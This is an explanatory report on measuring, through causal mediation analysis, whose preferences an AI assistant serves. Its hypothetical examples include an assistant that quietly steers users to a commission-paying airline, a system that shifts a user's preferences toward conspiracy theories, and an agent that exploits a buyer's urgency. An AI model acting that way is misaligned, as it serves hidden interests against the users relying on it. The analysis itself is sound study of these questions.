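# Identifying whose preferences an AI system serves: what causal mediation analysis can show

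## Who has a say in an AI system's behaviour, and the causal terms needed to compare them

Causal mediation analysis is a branch of statistics for estimating how much of a cause's effect travels by one route and how much by another. A medical researcher might use it to ask whether a drug lowers blood pressure directly or mostly because patients who take it lose weight. The same kind of question arises about AI systems. A traveller who asks a travel assistant for a flight to Lisbon and gets one recommendation might wonder whose wishes it reflects. The traveller wanted a cheap flight. The travel company that runs the assistant may earn a commission from one airline. The company that trained the underlying model had its own idea of a good answer. The recommendation may suit all of them, and the traveller cannot tell from reading it whose wishes produced it.

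In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users. One reason was fear of bias from sources including designers, commercial companies, governments and religious bodies. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that, in prolonged use, people have no reliable way to tell whether responses serve their own interests or the developer's interest in keeping them engaged.

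A bad recommendation is weak evidence that an AI system serves interests other than the user's, because it can fail the user without favouring anyone else. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) treats the shopper, the shopper's AI agent and the selling platform as having different objectives. It gives the example of a person who asks an agent to "Buy a reliable laptop for work". The agent might pick the cheapest machine with decent reviews and ignore the weight, looks and brand that the shopper cared about but never mentioned.

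### The people and their channels

Four parties matter most here. The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator is the business that deploys it in a product, the user is the person who talks to it, and a rater is someone whose judgements of answers the developer uses in training.

The developer acts earliest and has the most ways to influence the system's behaviour. It chooses the text the model first learns from. The many people who wrote that text also have some say, though they wrote it for other purposes. The developer then hires raters to compare or score sample answers, and gives them written guidelines. It commonly trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings, and adjusts the main model to favour answers that the reward model scores highly.

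Ratings can depend on who the raters are. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports a regression of ratings on the raters' country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and participants aged 51 to 60 found them 40.6% less helpful than younger participants did. A developer can therefore also shape the system through its choice of raters, whether or not it means to. How much these differences carry over to the trained model is a separate question.

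Some developers also write down how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith state that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, the company uses the text in training both to produce synthetic data and to rank responses, so a sentence in the constitution can influence the model by either route. Askell and Carlsmith also mention more specialised guidelines that Anthropic may use mainly in training without publishing them widely.

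The operator influences the model's behaviour mainly through the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) gives the example of an airline whose system prompt forbids the customer-service assistant to discuss the weather, presumably so that it does not seem to be predicting delays. The user may not be able to see such instructions.

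Reading the system prompt alone would do little to establish who shaped a model's behaviour, because the training channel can carry similar material. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its core values. The description was not in the system prompt, and Anthropic confirmed that it had been part of training.

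Users influence a system through the messages they type and, increasingly, through a stored profile of saved preferences, custom instructions and memories of earlier conversations. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of intended model behaviour. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on how conversations and memories should inform the model's picture of what people want. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the reason that models must use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. A larger share of a user's influence may then pass through what the model infers about them rather than through what they ask for.

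The last group is third parties whose text the system reads while it works, such as a hotel whose web page turns up in a search. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in this text as information, not as commands, but information can also influence a recommendation.

AI developers publish rankings of these parties. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" running from OpenAI through "developers" (its word for the businesses called operators here) to users. Neither operators nor users can override the hard rules. Defaults apply until somebody asks for something else, so a user who asks to be roasted should generally get their wish despite a default against abuse. Anthropic describes a similar layered system, in which operators customise Claude within Anthropic's bounds and users adjust it within the operator's. An operator can, for example,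 stop users from changing the language of the answers. A user's request for Portuguese should then have no effect, although the same request may determine the language if the operator allows changes. One party's influence can therefore depend on another's choices, which will complicate any attempt to divide credit for the system's behaviour between them.

All of this describes intentions, and OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Training can lag behind revisions, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The company also says it intends to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue. In causal terms, this is a promise that the path from the company's interest in revenue to the model's responses is closed, and outsiders need a way to test it.

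### The causal graph of an AI system

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects directly. An alarm clock affects when a person wakes, and when they wake affects whether they catch the bus, so the graph is alarm → waking time → bus. A missing arrow means that one thing has no direct effect on another. There is no arrow from the alarm to the bus because the alarm affects whether the person catches the bus only by changing when they wake.

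The channels above give this graph:

- developer's preferences → specification or constitution, rating guidelines, choice of training text, choice of raters
- specification or constitution → training text, ratings
- rating guidelines, choice of raters, raters' preferences → ratings
- training text, ratings → trained model
- operator's preferences → system prompt
- user's preferences → message, stored profile
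- trained model, system prompt, message, stored profile, third-party text → answer

In this graph, the operator's preferences affect the answer only through the system prompt. The graph needs more arrows if the operator also retrains the model on its own data or edits answers before the user sees them. It also needs an arrow from the developer to the system prompt if the developer runs its own product. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* raises the possibility that long use shifts users' preferences towards what the system can more easily satisfy. Causal graphs of this type cannot contain loops, so today's answer and tomorrow's preferences have to be separate points, with an arrow from the answer to the preferences.

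Culture also influences nearly everything on the list. Developers, raters, operators, users and the writers of the training text often share a culture, which is partly why their preferences are similar.

### Aligned with whom?

The graph represents several people's preferences separately, with no single node for "human values". Researchers usually call a system aligned when it pursues the goals that people want it to pursue, but this definition doesn't specify which people. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two cases. In direct alignment, a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whether or not it harms others. In social alignment, its goals are consistent with those of society at large, taking into account the welfare of everyone affected. The two differ in whether they account for externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed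 to them nor receive compensation.

Their "operator" is whoever creates, operates and controls the system. They acknowledge that different entities could do each of these. This is normal for a commercial assistant. Their scheme has one operator and one society, so it has no obvious place for a travel company that disagrees with its model's developer.

In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it increases political polarisation, and carries on. They class this as a failure of social alignment. In another version, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, and they class it as a failure of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The model behaves the same way in both versions and only Mark's preferences differ, so nobody could tell from its behaviour alone which failure had occurred.

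LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, goes further and drops the idea that a model can be aligned in general. The argument uses the economic concept of a principal, someone who delegates a task to an agent. LaCroix argues that every instance of misalignment is "indexed to a particular principal or set of ...", so a model can be well aligned with one principal and misaligned with another.

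LaCroix locates misalignment along three axes: how well the system's formal objective captures the true goal, how much the principals can observe and verify, and which principals count. Improvement on one axis does not guarantee improvement on the others, so a transparent system that performs well can still favour one group at another's expense. LaCroix also distinguishes shareholders, who create, deploy, use or profit from a system, from stakeholders, whom it affects. LaCroix expects the most consequential misalignment to occur when the two groups are different people.

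The indexing seems right, and the rest of this report depends on it, because a claim about whose preferences a system carries has to name somebody. But both accounts define alignment as a match between the system's goals or objective function and a person's goals, and a match can be accidental. The travel assistant might recommend what its operator would like because the operator's favoured airline is the cheapest, in which case it would have given the same answer without any operator instruction. We need causal terms to distinguish a match from an influence.

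### The causal terms

*Observation and intervention.* Observing a variable means seeing what value it has, and intervening on it means setting that value. Someone who sees umbrellas going up can infer that it is raining, but handing out umbrellas will not make it rain. Statisticians write the probability of an outcome Y after observing X = x as P(Y | X = x), and after setting X to x as P(Y | do(X = x)). Comparing the assistants of operators who already favour an airline with those of operators who do not is observation, whereas adding an instruction to favour the airline to one assistant's system prompt, and changing nothing else, is intervention.

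A *potential outcome* is what would happen under a given condition, whether or not that condition occurs. For a person with a headache, the two potential outcomes are the state of the head an hour after taking a tablet, Y(1), and its state at the same time without the tablet, Y(0). The person only experiences one of them, so if the headache goes after they take the tablet, it might have gone anyway. With an AI system, anyone who controls the system prompt can send the same message with and without an instruction and see something close to both potential outcomes, apart from the randomness with which models generate text. Seeing the effect of a different set of raters is harder, because it would mean training the model again.

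*Total effect.* Suppose a group of people would sleep seven hours on average without afternoon coffee and six and a half with it. The total effect of the coffee is minus half an hour, by whatever route it comes about. In symbols it is the average difference between the two potential outcomes,

TE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the average. If an assistant would recommend the partner airline in 60 of 100 requests with the operator's instruction and in 25 without it, the total effect of the instruction is 35 percentage points.

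A *confounder* is a common cause that makes two variables move together without either causing the other. Larger fires, for example, draw more firefighters and do more damage, so damage rises with the number of firefighters even though they do not cause it. An operator that caters to business travellers may write a system prompt favouring flexible tickets, and its users will mostly ask for flexible tickets too. An analyst who compared that operator with a budget one would credit the system prompt with recommendations that the users' messages had produced.

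A *mediator* is a variable on the path from cause to effect. For example, a speed camera reduces crashes by making drivers slow down, so speed is the mediator. The camera may also cause a few crashes when drivers brake sharply at the sight of it. If the two effects happened to cancel, the total effect would be zero, and a researcher who measured only the total would conclude that cameras don't affect crashes. In the graph above, the system prompt is a mediator between the operator's preferences and the answer, and the ratings are a mediator between the raters' preferences and the trained model.

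Mediation analysis grew out of path analysis, which the geneticist Sewall Wright developed around 1920, partly to separate the effects of heredity and environment on the coat patterns of guinea pigs. Wright drew causal relations as arrows in a diagram and gave each arrow a number, assuming that every relation was linear. James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992, and Judea Pearl in 2001, removed that assumption by redefining the effects along the arrows as comparisons between potential outcomes.

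### Agreement and influence

To study whose views a model carries, researchers often ask it opinion-poll questions and compare its answers with those of different groups of people. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) does this across countries with questions from the World Values Survey, and finds that models tend to match opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile better than in Myanmar or Egypt. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) makes a similar comparison for reward models, and finds that they consistently favour some groups' opinions over others'. The ordering of the groups is fairly similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on one set of questions.

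These are measures of agreement, which can be high even when users' preferences have no influence. Suppose an assistant recommends morning flights to everyone because the operator earns more on them, and 80% of users like to fly in the morning. Its recommendations match the preferences of 80% of users, but it would have recommended the same flights if every user had preferred the evening. The total effect of users' preferences on its recommendations is therefore zero.

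The stable ordering of groups across reward models is ambiguous in the same way. The favoured groups might have supplied more of the raters, written more of the training text, or resembled the people who wrote the guidelines. Different people have a say under each explanation, but all three explanations could produce the same survey result.

Researchers can add interventions to a survey. The study of global opinion changed the language of its questions to see whether the models' answers would move towards the opinions of that language's speakers, and they did in over 82% of 240 combinations of baseline, model and country. That is good evidence that language affects the answers. It doesn't show whether the answers would have been different if Egyptians, say, had held other opinions when the training text was written, because a survey of a finished model can't vary those opinions. To credit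 a person with influence, an analyst has to compare what the system does with what it would have done if that person had wanted something else, and then find out which channel carried the difference.

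## What it means for a system to serve someone's preferences

The assistant that recommends morning flights to everyone can be compared with two others whose suggestions depend on what the user prefers:

| | If the user prefers mornings | If the user prefers evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed assistant | morning | morning |
| Responsive assistant | morning | evening |
| Contrary assistant | evening | morning |

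A user who prefers morning flights can't tell the fixed assistant from the responsive one by using them, because both suggest a morning flight. The contrary assistant is worse for this user than the fixed one, even though it is more sensitive to what the user wants.

### Agreement, benefit, transmission and serving

Let p be a person's actual preference and p′ another preference they might have had. Y(p) and Y(p′) are what the system would do in each case, and U(y) is how much the person, with preference p, likes behaviour y.

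*Agreement* means that U(Y(p)) is high, so the person likes what the system does. It depends on only this one potential outcome, and Y(p′) could be anything. For example, the fixed assistant agrees with everyone who prefers morning flights.

*Benefit* holds when the person's welfare W is higher with the system than without it, so W(with) − W(without) is positive. The person's preference is the same in both cases. What improves a person's welfare can also differ from what they like, as when a child hates the injection that protects them.

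*Transmission* means that Y(p) and Y(p′) differ or, if the system answers partly at random, that the probabilities of its answers differ under p and p′. The responsive and contrary assistants both transmit the user's preference.

*Serving* adds a direction. A system serves a person, relative to the alternative p′, when

E[U(Y(p)) − U(Y(p′))] > 0.

A system serves a person's preferences if the person likes what it does better than what it would have done if they had wanted something else. If someone who prefers to fly in the morning scores a morning flight as 1 and an evening flight as 0, the responsive assistant gets 1 − 0 = 1, the fixed assistant gets 1 − 1 = 0, and the contrary assistant gets 0 − 1 = −1.

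Political theorists drew a similar distinction, between power and luck, decades ago. Brian Barry described power as a person's ability to change outcomes "in the direction he desires", and luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying (Lukes and Haglund, 2005, *Power and Luck*). If Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens draws the same distinction between influence and agreement for American voters, who often get the policies they want because richer people want them too. Gilens and Benjamin Page describe ordinary citizens as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes".

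### Option sets and response incentives

Two formal ideas from other fields come close to transmission and serving. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study rules for combining many people's preferences into one AI model. A person's option set contains every result that they could bring about by changing their own report while everyone else's reports stay the same. If μ is the rule, θ′ₙ any report that person n might make and θ₋ₙ the reports of the others, then

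Oₙ(θ₋ₙ) = {μ(θ′ₙ, θ₋ₙ) : all possible θ′ₙ}.

The fixed assistant gives its user the option set {morning}, and the other two assistants give {morning, evening}. If an option set has more than one member, the person's report affects the outcome, but not necessarily in the way they want.

The direction comes from a further condition, that the rule is strategyproof, meaning nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favourite from a menu that depends only on what the others report. For one half of the proof, everything on the menu is something the person could get with some report. If an honest report didn't get them their favourite, a dishonest one would, so the rule wouldn't be strategyproof. The contrary assistant fails the condition because a morning flyer does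 better by claiming to like evenings.

Strategyproofness requires the serving inequality to hold for every alternative report, with "at least as well" in place of "better". This is sometimes too strict a test of whether a system serves someone. Wojtowicz and colleagues also model ordinary training on pooled ratings, and find that when raters' choices are somewhat random, a rater always gains by exaggerating. If p′ were just an exaggerated version of p, the rater would like Y(p′) better than Y(p), and the system would count as failing to serve someone whose views it follows. It seems more sensible to compare p with a preference for something different, and to state what that preference is.

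In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2025) divide a person's option set into freedom, which is influence over outcomes that matter to oneself, and power, which is influence over outcomes that matter to others. A user's message mostly affects the answer that user receives, whereas a rater's judgement affects the answers strangers receive.

The other related formal definition starts from the system's objective. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that makes a decision D to maximise some utility. A policy responds to a variable X if setting X to some value x would change the decision in at least one possible set of circumstances ε, so that Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε). X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it.

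Their example is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. In this imaginary population, race affects which high school people attend, the school affects their education, and gender affects neither. The predictor's inputs are the applicant's school and gender. To find which variables can have a response incentive, one deletes the arrows into the decision (here, the predicted grade) from observations that add no useful information, then looks for variables that still have a directed path to the decision. This removes the arrow from gender but leaves the path race → high school → predicted grade, so race can have a response incentive even though it is not an input. Hiding the applicant's school from the predictor would remove this incentive.

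This predictor does not serve race or the applicants' wishes about it. A response incentive does not specify the direction of the response, and whether it is desirable depends on the variable. Designers might want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button but not to an applicant's race. Response incentives are also a property of optimal policies, and a trained system that falls short of the optimum may respond to gender anyway. A response incentive on users' preferences is therefore a reason to expect transmission, but someone still has to check for it in the trained system.

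### From moving behaviour to serving a person

The case for using interventions to find out whom a system serves runs as follows:

1. If a system serves someone, different preferences on that person's part would have produced different behaviour.
2. Varying the person's input measures this dependence.
3. The system serves the person whose input moves its behaviour most.

The first premise follows from the definition of serving, so anyone who disputes it is disputing whether the definition is a good one. In everyday speech, a lighthouse serves sailors even though their wishes don't change its beam. We can say instead that the lighthouse benefits sailors, so little is lost by using "serve" in the narrower sense.

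Basteck and Lojkine also give a reason to think that benefit and influence can't be separated in every situation. They compare strategyproof rules in settings where any outcome might be a person's favourite. One rule leaves the person at least as well off as another, whatever everybody wants, exactly when the person's menu under the first rule always includes everything on their menu under the second. A voter without influence can do well while the majority happens to agree with them, but needs a larger menu to do better whatever anyone wants.

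The second premise is weaker, because an input is not a preference. A shopper may care about a laptop's weight and never mention it. A tester who adds "it must be light" to the shopper's message and sees a large effect learns how the shopping agent treats such requests, but not that it serves this shopper. A test can also miss a preference that the system does serve. A user who wants cheap flights may reveal this in the message, the saved profile and past bookings, and if the tester edits only the message, the profile and bookings will still lead the system to favour cheap flights. The premise therefore holds for the input, but it extends to the preference only if a person who wanted something else would have changed their input as the tester did, and changed nothing else that the system responds to.

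The third premise is false. The contrary assistant is a counterexample, and adding a sign would not be enough to fix the premise. A user who switches from English to Portuguese changes every word of the answer, while an operator who swaps one airline for another may change only one. Counting changed words would give the user more weight, even if that one word is all the operator cares about. Measuring how much each of them likes the change would require someone to compare the strength of the user's wishes with that of the operator's.

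An operator can also influence recommendations by limiting the options. Suppose the operator restricts the assistant to three partner airlines, and the assistant picks the user's favourite of the three. A tester who varies only the user's request will find that it determines every recommendation, even though the operator chose the three airlines and the user may have wanted a fourth.

A more defensible definition is that a system serves each person to the extent that changing that person's input shifts its behaviour toward what they prefer. This has to be assessed over a stated range of alternatives, with the other parties' inputs also stated. Under this definition, a system can serve several people at once, and the results may not necessarily rank them.

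### Two people who want the same thing

Suppose an assistant recommends the partner airline if either the operator's system prompt or the user's message favours it, and both do. If either the operator or the user stopped favouring the airline, the assistant would still recommend it because of the other. Neither makes a difference alone, so by the definition above the assistant serves neither of them, which seems wrong.

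The best reply is to test other possible situations as well as the actual one. Each party may or may not favour the partner airline, which gives four combinations, and the assistant recommends the airline in three of them. The user's preference changes the recommendation only when the operator doesn't favour the airline, so its average effect is one half if the tester weights the operator's two possible preferences equally. The operator's average effect is also one half. If the assistant obeyed only the operator, the operator's average effect would be one and the user's would be zero. Similarly, on Barry's account of power, an actor has more power the more opposition they can overcome. But when both parties favour the airline, there may be no further fact about which of them the recommendation served.

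The averages depend on the weight given to each combination. Voting theorists call a voter successful if the result matches their vote, and decisive if changing their vote would have changed the result. If every combination of votes is equally likely, the probability of success is one half plus half the probability of being decisive. In a majority vote among three people, each is then decisive half the time and successful three quarters of the time. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) points out that a relationship this simple holds only under this assumption. For example, if the three voters always agree, each always succeeds but is never decisive.

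When two groups mostly want the same things, an observer also has few cases that show whose preferences are being served. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the rich win* that rich and middle-income Americans agree on policy more than 90% of the time. When they disagree, the rich win 53% of the time. A study of who influences policy has to rely on those few disagreements, but someone who can edit both a system prompt and a user's message can create as many disagreements as they need.

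### Benefits, reversals and wishes used as evidence

A system may benefit someone without responding to them. Basteck and Lojkine mention the slave of a benevolent master, who can be well off without having any power. Similarly, an AI system that gives everybody the same accurate safety warning can be said to benefit its users without serving them. A tester should still look for an earlier cause of the benefit, because a benefit that keeps recurring may have one.

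Keith Dowding argued that capitalists are "systematically lucky", since the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund object that a match between interests and outcomes that persists for years can't be chance alone. They argue that capitalists constrain politicians just by doing business, because governments' electoral prospects depend on how capitalists behave. Similarly, a developer may make an assistant polite because rude ones lose customers. One user's message might then have no effect on the assistant's politeness, even though the developer would have trained it differently if users in general had preferred bluntness.

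A system that reliably does the opposite of what someone wants transmits their preference but has a negative serving score. For example, a selling agent might raise its price when it learns that the buyer is in a hurry. The negative score is correct until the buyer notices the pattern and adapts to it. Suppose an assistant always suggests the opposite of the flight time a user requests. A user who knows this and wants a morning flight will ask for an evening one. The assistant's suggestion then matches the user's preference, because the user chose the message with the reversal in mind. Tests that swap messages would miss this, because the suggestion still moves in the opposite direction from the message.

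A wish that matters only as evidence is harder to deal with. A craving for ice can be a sign of iron deficiency, so a doctor who hears about it may order a blood test. The craving changed what the doctor did, but the doctor was not trying to get the patient ice. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that ratings in AI training usually work like this. A rater who compares two answers for harmlessness is giving information about a standard, not stating a wish as an end user, though a rater might also act as an authority who decides what the standard is.

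A tester can tell whether a system serves a wish or only uses it as evidence of some fact by supplying that fact separately and then varying the wish. A doctor who already has a full set of blood results will do nothing different on hearing that the patient wants ice, whereas a waiter who knows the same results will still bring it. This works only if the tester has guessed the right fact. A system that serves people also treats their words as evidence, since it has to infer what they want. The test is therefore whether the wish still has an effect once the system has all the other information the wish might reveal.

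### Preferences that the system produced

So far the person's preference has come before the system's behaviour, but a system can also change the preference. In the main example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out not wanting to see them and scores the first showing at −100. That showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system's objective is to maximise the sum of Bob's scores, each based on what he wants at the time, then repeatedly showing him the theories produces a positive total from the third step on.

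Bob ends up satisfied, so there is agreement. Whether there is transmission depends on which of his preferences one varies. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy for this objective is to show Bob the theories regardless of what he wanted at the start, so his starting preference has no effect on what the system does. The objective leads the system to produce a preference in Bob that it can satisfy.

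One reply is to specify the date of the preference, just as LaCroix specifies the principal. Serving Bob as he was in March and serving Bob as he is in June are separate claims, and each needs its own comparison. If the system scored everything by Bob's starting preference, it would do nothing if Bob began as a sceptic and show him the theories if he began as a believer, so it would serve Bob as he was at the start. The drawback is that if the believer later lost interest by chance, the system would try to convert him back.

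Specifying when Bob holds each preference does not settle which one should count, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that the formal structure can settle it. The influence might look welcome if the same numbers described a different situation, such as Bob hating piano practice until he became good at it. They compare eight objectives and find fault with all of them. Some reward influence that the person may not want, while others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. One allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every preference the person might come to have, and in Bob's case only inaction qualifies.

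A system's influence on a person's preferences is easier to measure than to judge. Carroll and colleagues compare how the person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. Everitt and colleagues define a related incentive, which exists when a system can raise its utility through its decision's effect on a variable such as the user's opinion. They note that this incentive corresponds to a natural indirect effect, a standard quantity in mediation analysis. Related work on path-specific objectives tries to remove such indirect effects from what a system optimises.

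### Norms instead of preferences

All of this assumes that preferences are worth tracking, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that they are the wrong target for AI alignment. People construct their preferences from deeper values, often in response to social pressure, and those preferences vary with context and change over time. Some people also prefer to hurt others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align an AI system with the norms appropriate to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, who respects the user's values and autonomy but may refuse to help with harm.

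A researcher testing whose preferences an AI system serves has to decide what to vary. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes AI that aligns with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and got it. His instruction fully determined the outcome, but the outcome was not what he really wanted. An experiment that varied his instructions would have made the arrangement seem to serve him very well.

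If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, it is not always better for a user's preferences to have more effect on what an assistant does. An angry user's wish to hurt someone should have no effect on whether the assistant helps, but the same user's wishes should have a large effect when they plan a holiday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant trained on norms must still learn what each user prefers. The norms would determine how large each effect should be, and interventions would measure its actual size.

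The question of whose preferences count also applies to norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, and they warn that a project to optimise humanity's aggregate preferences would more likely end in "a tyranny of creator values". Whether developers alone set a norm depends on whether the norm, and the behaviour that follows from it, would have been different if users or the public had judged differently. This is the same kind of causal question as before, but the variable is now a person's judgement about how an assistant should behave rather than their wish about a particular answer.

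The serving inequality requires people to say which of two outcomes they prefer, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some options are incomparable even for one person. Someone torn between a career abroad and staying near their parents may have no ranking of the two. An experiment could still show that this person's values affected the assistant's advice, but not that the advice moved in the direction they preferred.

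## Direct and indirect effects, with a worked example

An operator's preference can affect an assistant's answers by more than one route. Suppose an airline pays a travel company a commission on every booking. The company might add a line to its assistant's system prompt telling it to favour the airline. It might also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, such as conversations in which the assistant recommends the airline. If the assistant then recommends a more expensive flight, the prompt and the fine-tuning may both have contributed.

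There are several ways to divide a total effect into direct and indirect effects. An invented example shows how these methods differ. Many travel companies have assistants that all started from the same model. X is 1 if a company has a commission deal with an airline and 0 if it does not. M is 1 if the assistant's system prompt contains the line favouring the airline. Y is 1 if the assistant recommends the airline's flight to a customer who could have had a cheaper one. Every company with a deal fine-tunes its model, and no other company does. The graph has no variable for fine-tuning, so the direct arrow from X to Y represents its effect.

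The average of Y is the share of requests in which the assistant recommends the dearer flight:

| | No line in the prompt (M = 0) | Line in the prompt (M = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No deal (X = 0) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Deal (X = 1) | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Of the companies without a deal, 10% have the line anyway, perhaps because the airline is punctual. Of the companies with a deal, 90% have it, and the rest rely on fine-tuning alone. We assume the two groups are otherwise alike, so the differences in the table are effects of the deal and the prompt.

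Without the deal, the assistant recommends the more expensive flight with an average probability of 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.13. With the deal, the average probability is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.74, so the total effect of the deal is 0.74 − 0.13 = 0.61. A company with a deal wants the assistant to recommend the more expensive flight. If the company scores each such recommendation as 1 and any other as 0, the assistant's average score is 0.74 with the deal and would be 0.13 without it. The serving score is the difference between these averages, so it is also 0.61.

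### Holding the prompt fixed

The simplest way to separate the routes is to stop the prompt from varying. Let Y(x, m) be what a company's assistant would recommend if somebody set the deal to x and the prompt to m. The controlled direct effect is

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)].

If every company used the same prompt, the deal would raise the probability that an assistant recommends the more expensive flight by 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 when no prompt contains the line, and by 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 when every prompt contains it.

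The two values differ because the fine-tuned model responds more strongly to the line. This is an interaction: the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. In the example, the larger value is four times the smaller, and in medical data the ratio can be greater. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* (2026) estimates how much bystander CPR improves the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest with good brain function. The mediator is whether the patient's circulation returns before they reach hospital. If circulation returned in no patients, CPR would add 0.65 percentage points to that chance. If it returned in all of them, CPR would add 10.31 points, about 16 times as much.

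### The nested quantity Y(1, M(0))

Neither 0.10 nor 0.40 describes the companies as they are, since some have the line and others don't. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines a natural direct effect that lets the prompt vary from company to company:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))].

M(0) is the prompt that a company would have without the deal, and M(1) is the prompt it would have with the deal. The second term, Y(0, M(0)), is simply what the assistant would recommend without the deal. The first term is harder, because it has one potential outcome inside another. For a single company, it means the following:

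1. Imagine the company without the deal, and note whether its prompt contains the line. This is M(0).
2. Now imagine the company with the deal, so that it has fine-tuned its model.
3. Give the fine-tuned model the prompt from the first step, even if the company would have changed the prompt because of the deal.
4. See what the assistant recommends. This is Y(1, M(0)).

For a company that adds the line only because of the deal, Y(1, M(0)) is what its fine-tuned model would recommend without the line. In the example, nobody sees this recommendation, because the deal leads the company both to fine-tune the model and to add the line. A company that would have had the line anyway has the same prompt with or without the deal, so its Y(1, M(0)) is what its assistant recommends with the deal.

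To get the average, recall that 90% of companies would have no line without the deal and 10% would have it. Combining those prompts with the fine-tuned model gives 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.26. This assumes that fine-tuning has the same average effect on the companies that would have had the line anyway as on the others. Subtracting the 0.13 from the case without the deal leaves a natural direct effect of 0.13. (That the two numbers are equal is a coincidence.)

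The natural direct effect is how much more often assistants would recommend the more expensive flight if every company had the deal but kept the prompt it would have had without one. Pearl finds the same idea in an American ruling on workplace discrimination, in which the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else had been the same. The employee's qualifications, which are held fixed, correspond to the prompt in the flight example.

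### Why the indirect effect needs a different definition

Pearl explains that the indirect effect can't be measured in the same way, because holding a variable fixed can't leave only the route through the prompt open. Fixing M blocks the prompt route because M lies on it, but no variable lies on the direct arrow from X to Y. Fixing X would block the direct route, but it would also keep the prompt from changing.

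Pearl's solution is to leave the deal off and change the prompt as the deal would have changed it. This gives the natural indirect effect:

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))].

The natural indirect effect is how much more often the assistants would recommend the more expensive flight if no company had a deal, but each wrote the prompt it would have written with one. The new average is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.37, so the effect is 0.37 − 0.13 = 0.24.

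The total indirect effect makes the same change to the prompt with the deal on:

TIE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))].

If every company had a deal and had fine-tuned its model, the effect of the deal also changing their prompts would be 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48.

All of these effects are differences between cells of one table, which combines each version of the model with each version of the prompt:

| | Prompts as they would be without the deal | Prompts as they would be with the deal |
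|---|---|---|
| Model without fine-tuning | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The natural direct effect is the change down the left-hand column, the natural indirect effect is the change along the top row, and the total indirect effect is the change along the bottom row. The total effect is the change from the top left cell to the bottom right cell.

Names for these effects vary between papers, so comparing results requires checking the formulas as well as the names. For example, *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) uses "natural indirect effect" for the effect in the bottom row, which James Robins and Sander Greenland had called the total indirect effect.

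### The mediation formula

The same calculation works for a mediator with any number of values. Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, writes it as

NDE = Σₘ [E(Y | X = 1, M = m) − E(Y | X = 0, M = m)] × P(M = m | X = 0)

NIE = Σₘ E(Y | X = 0, M = m) × [P(M = m | X = 1) − P(M = m | X = 0)].

The first line averages the difference the deal makes with each prompt, weighted by how common that prompt is without the deal. In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.13. For each prompt, the second line multiplies the rate at which the system recommends the expensive option without the deal by the change the deal causes in that prompt's frequency.

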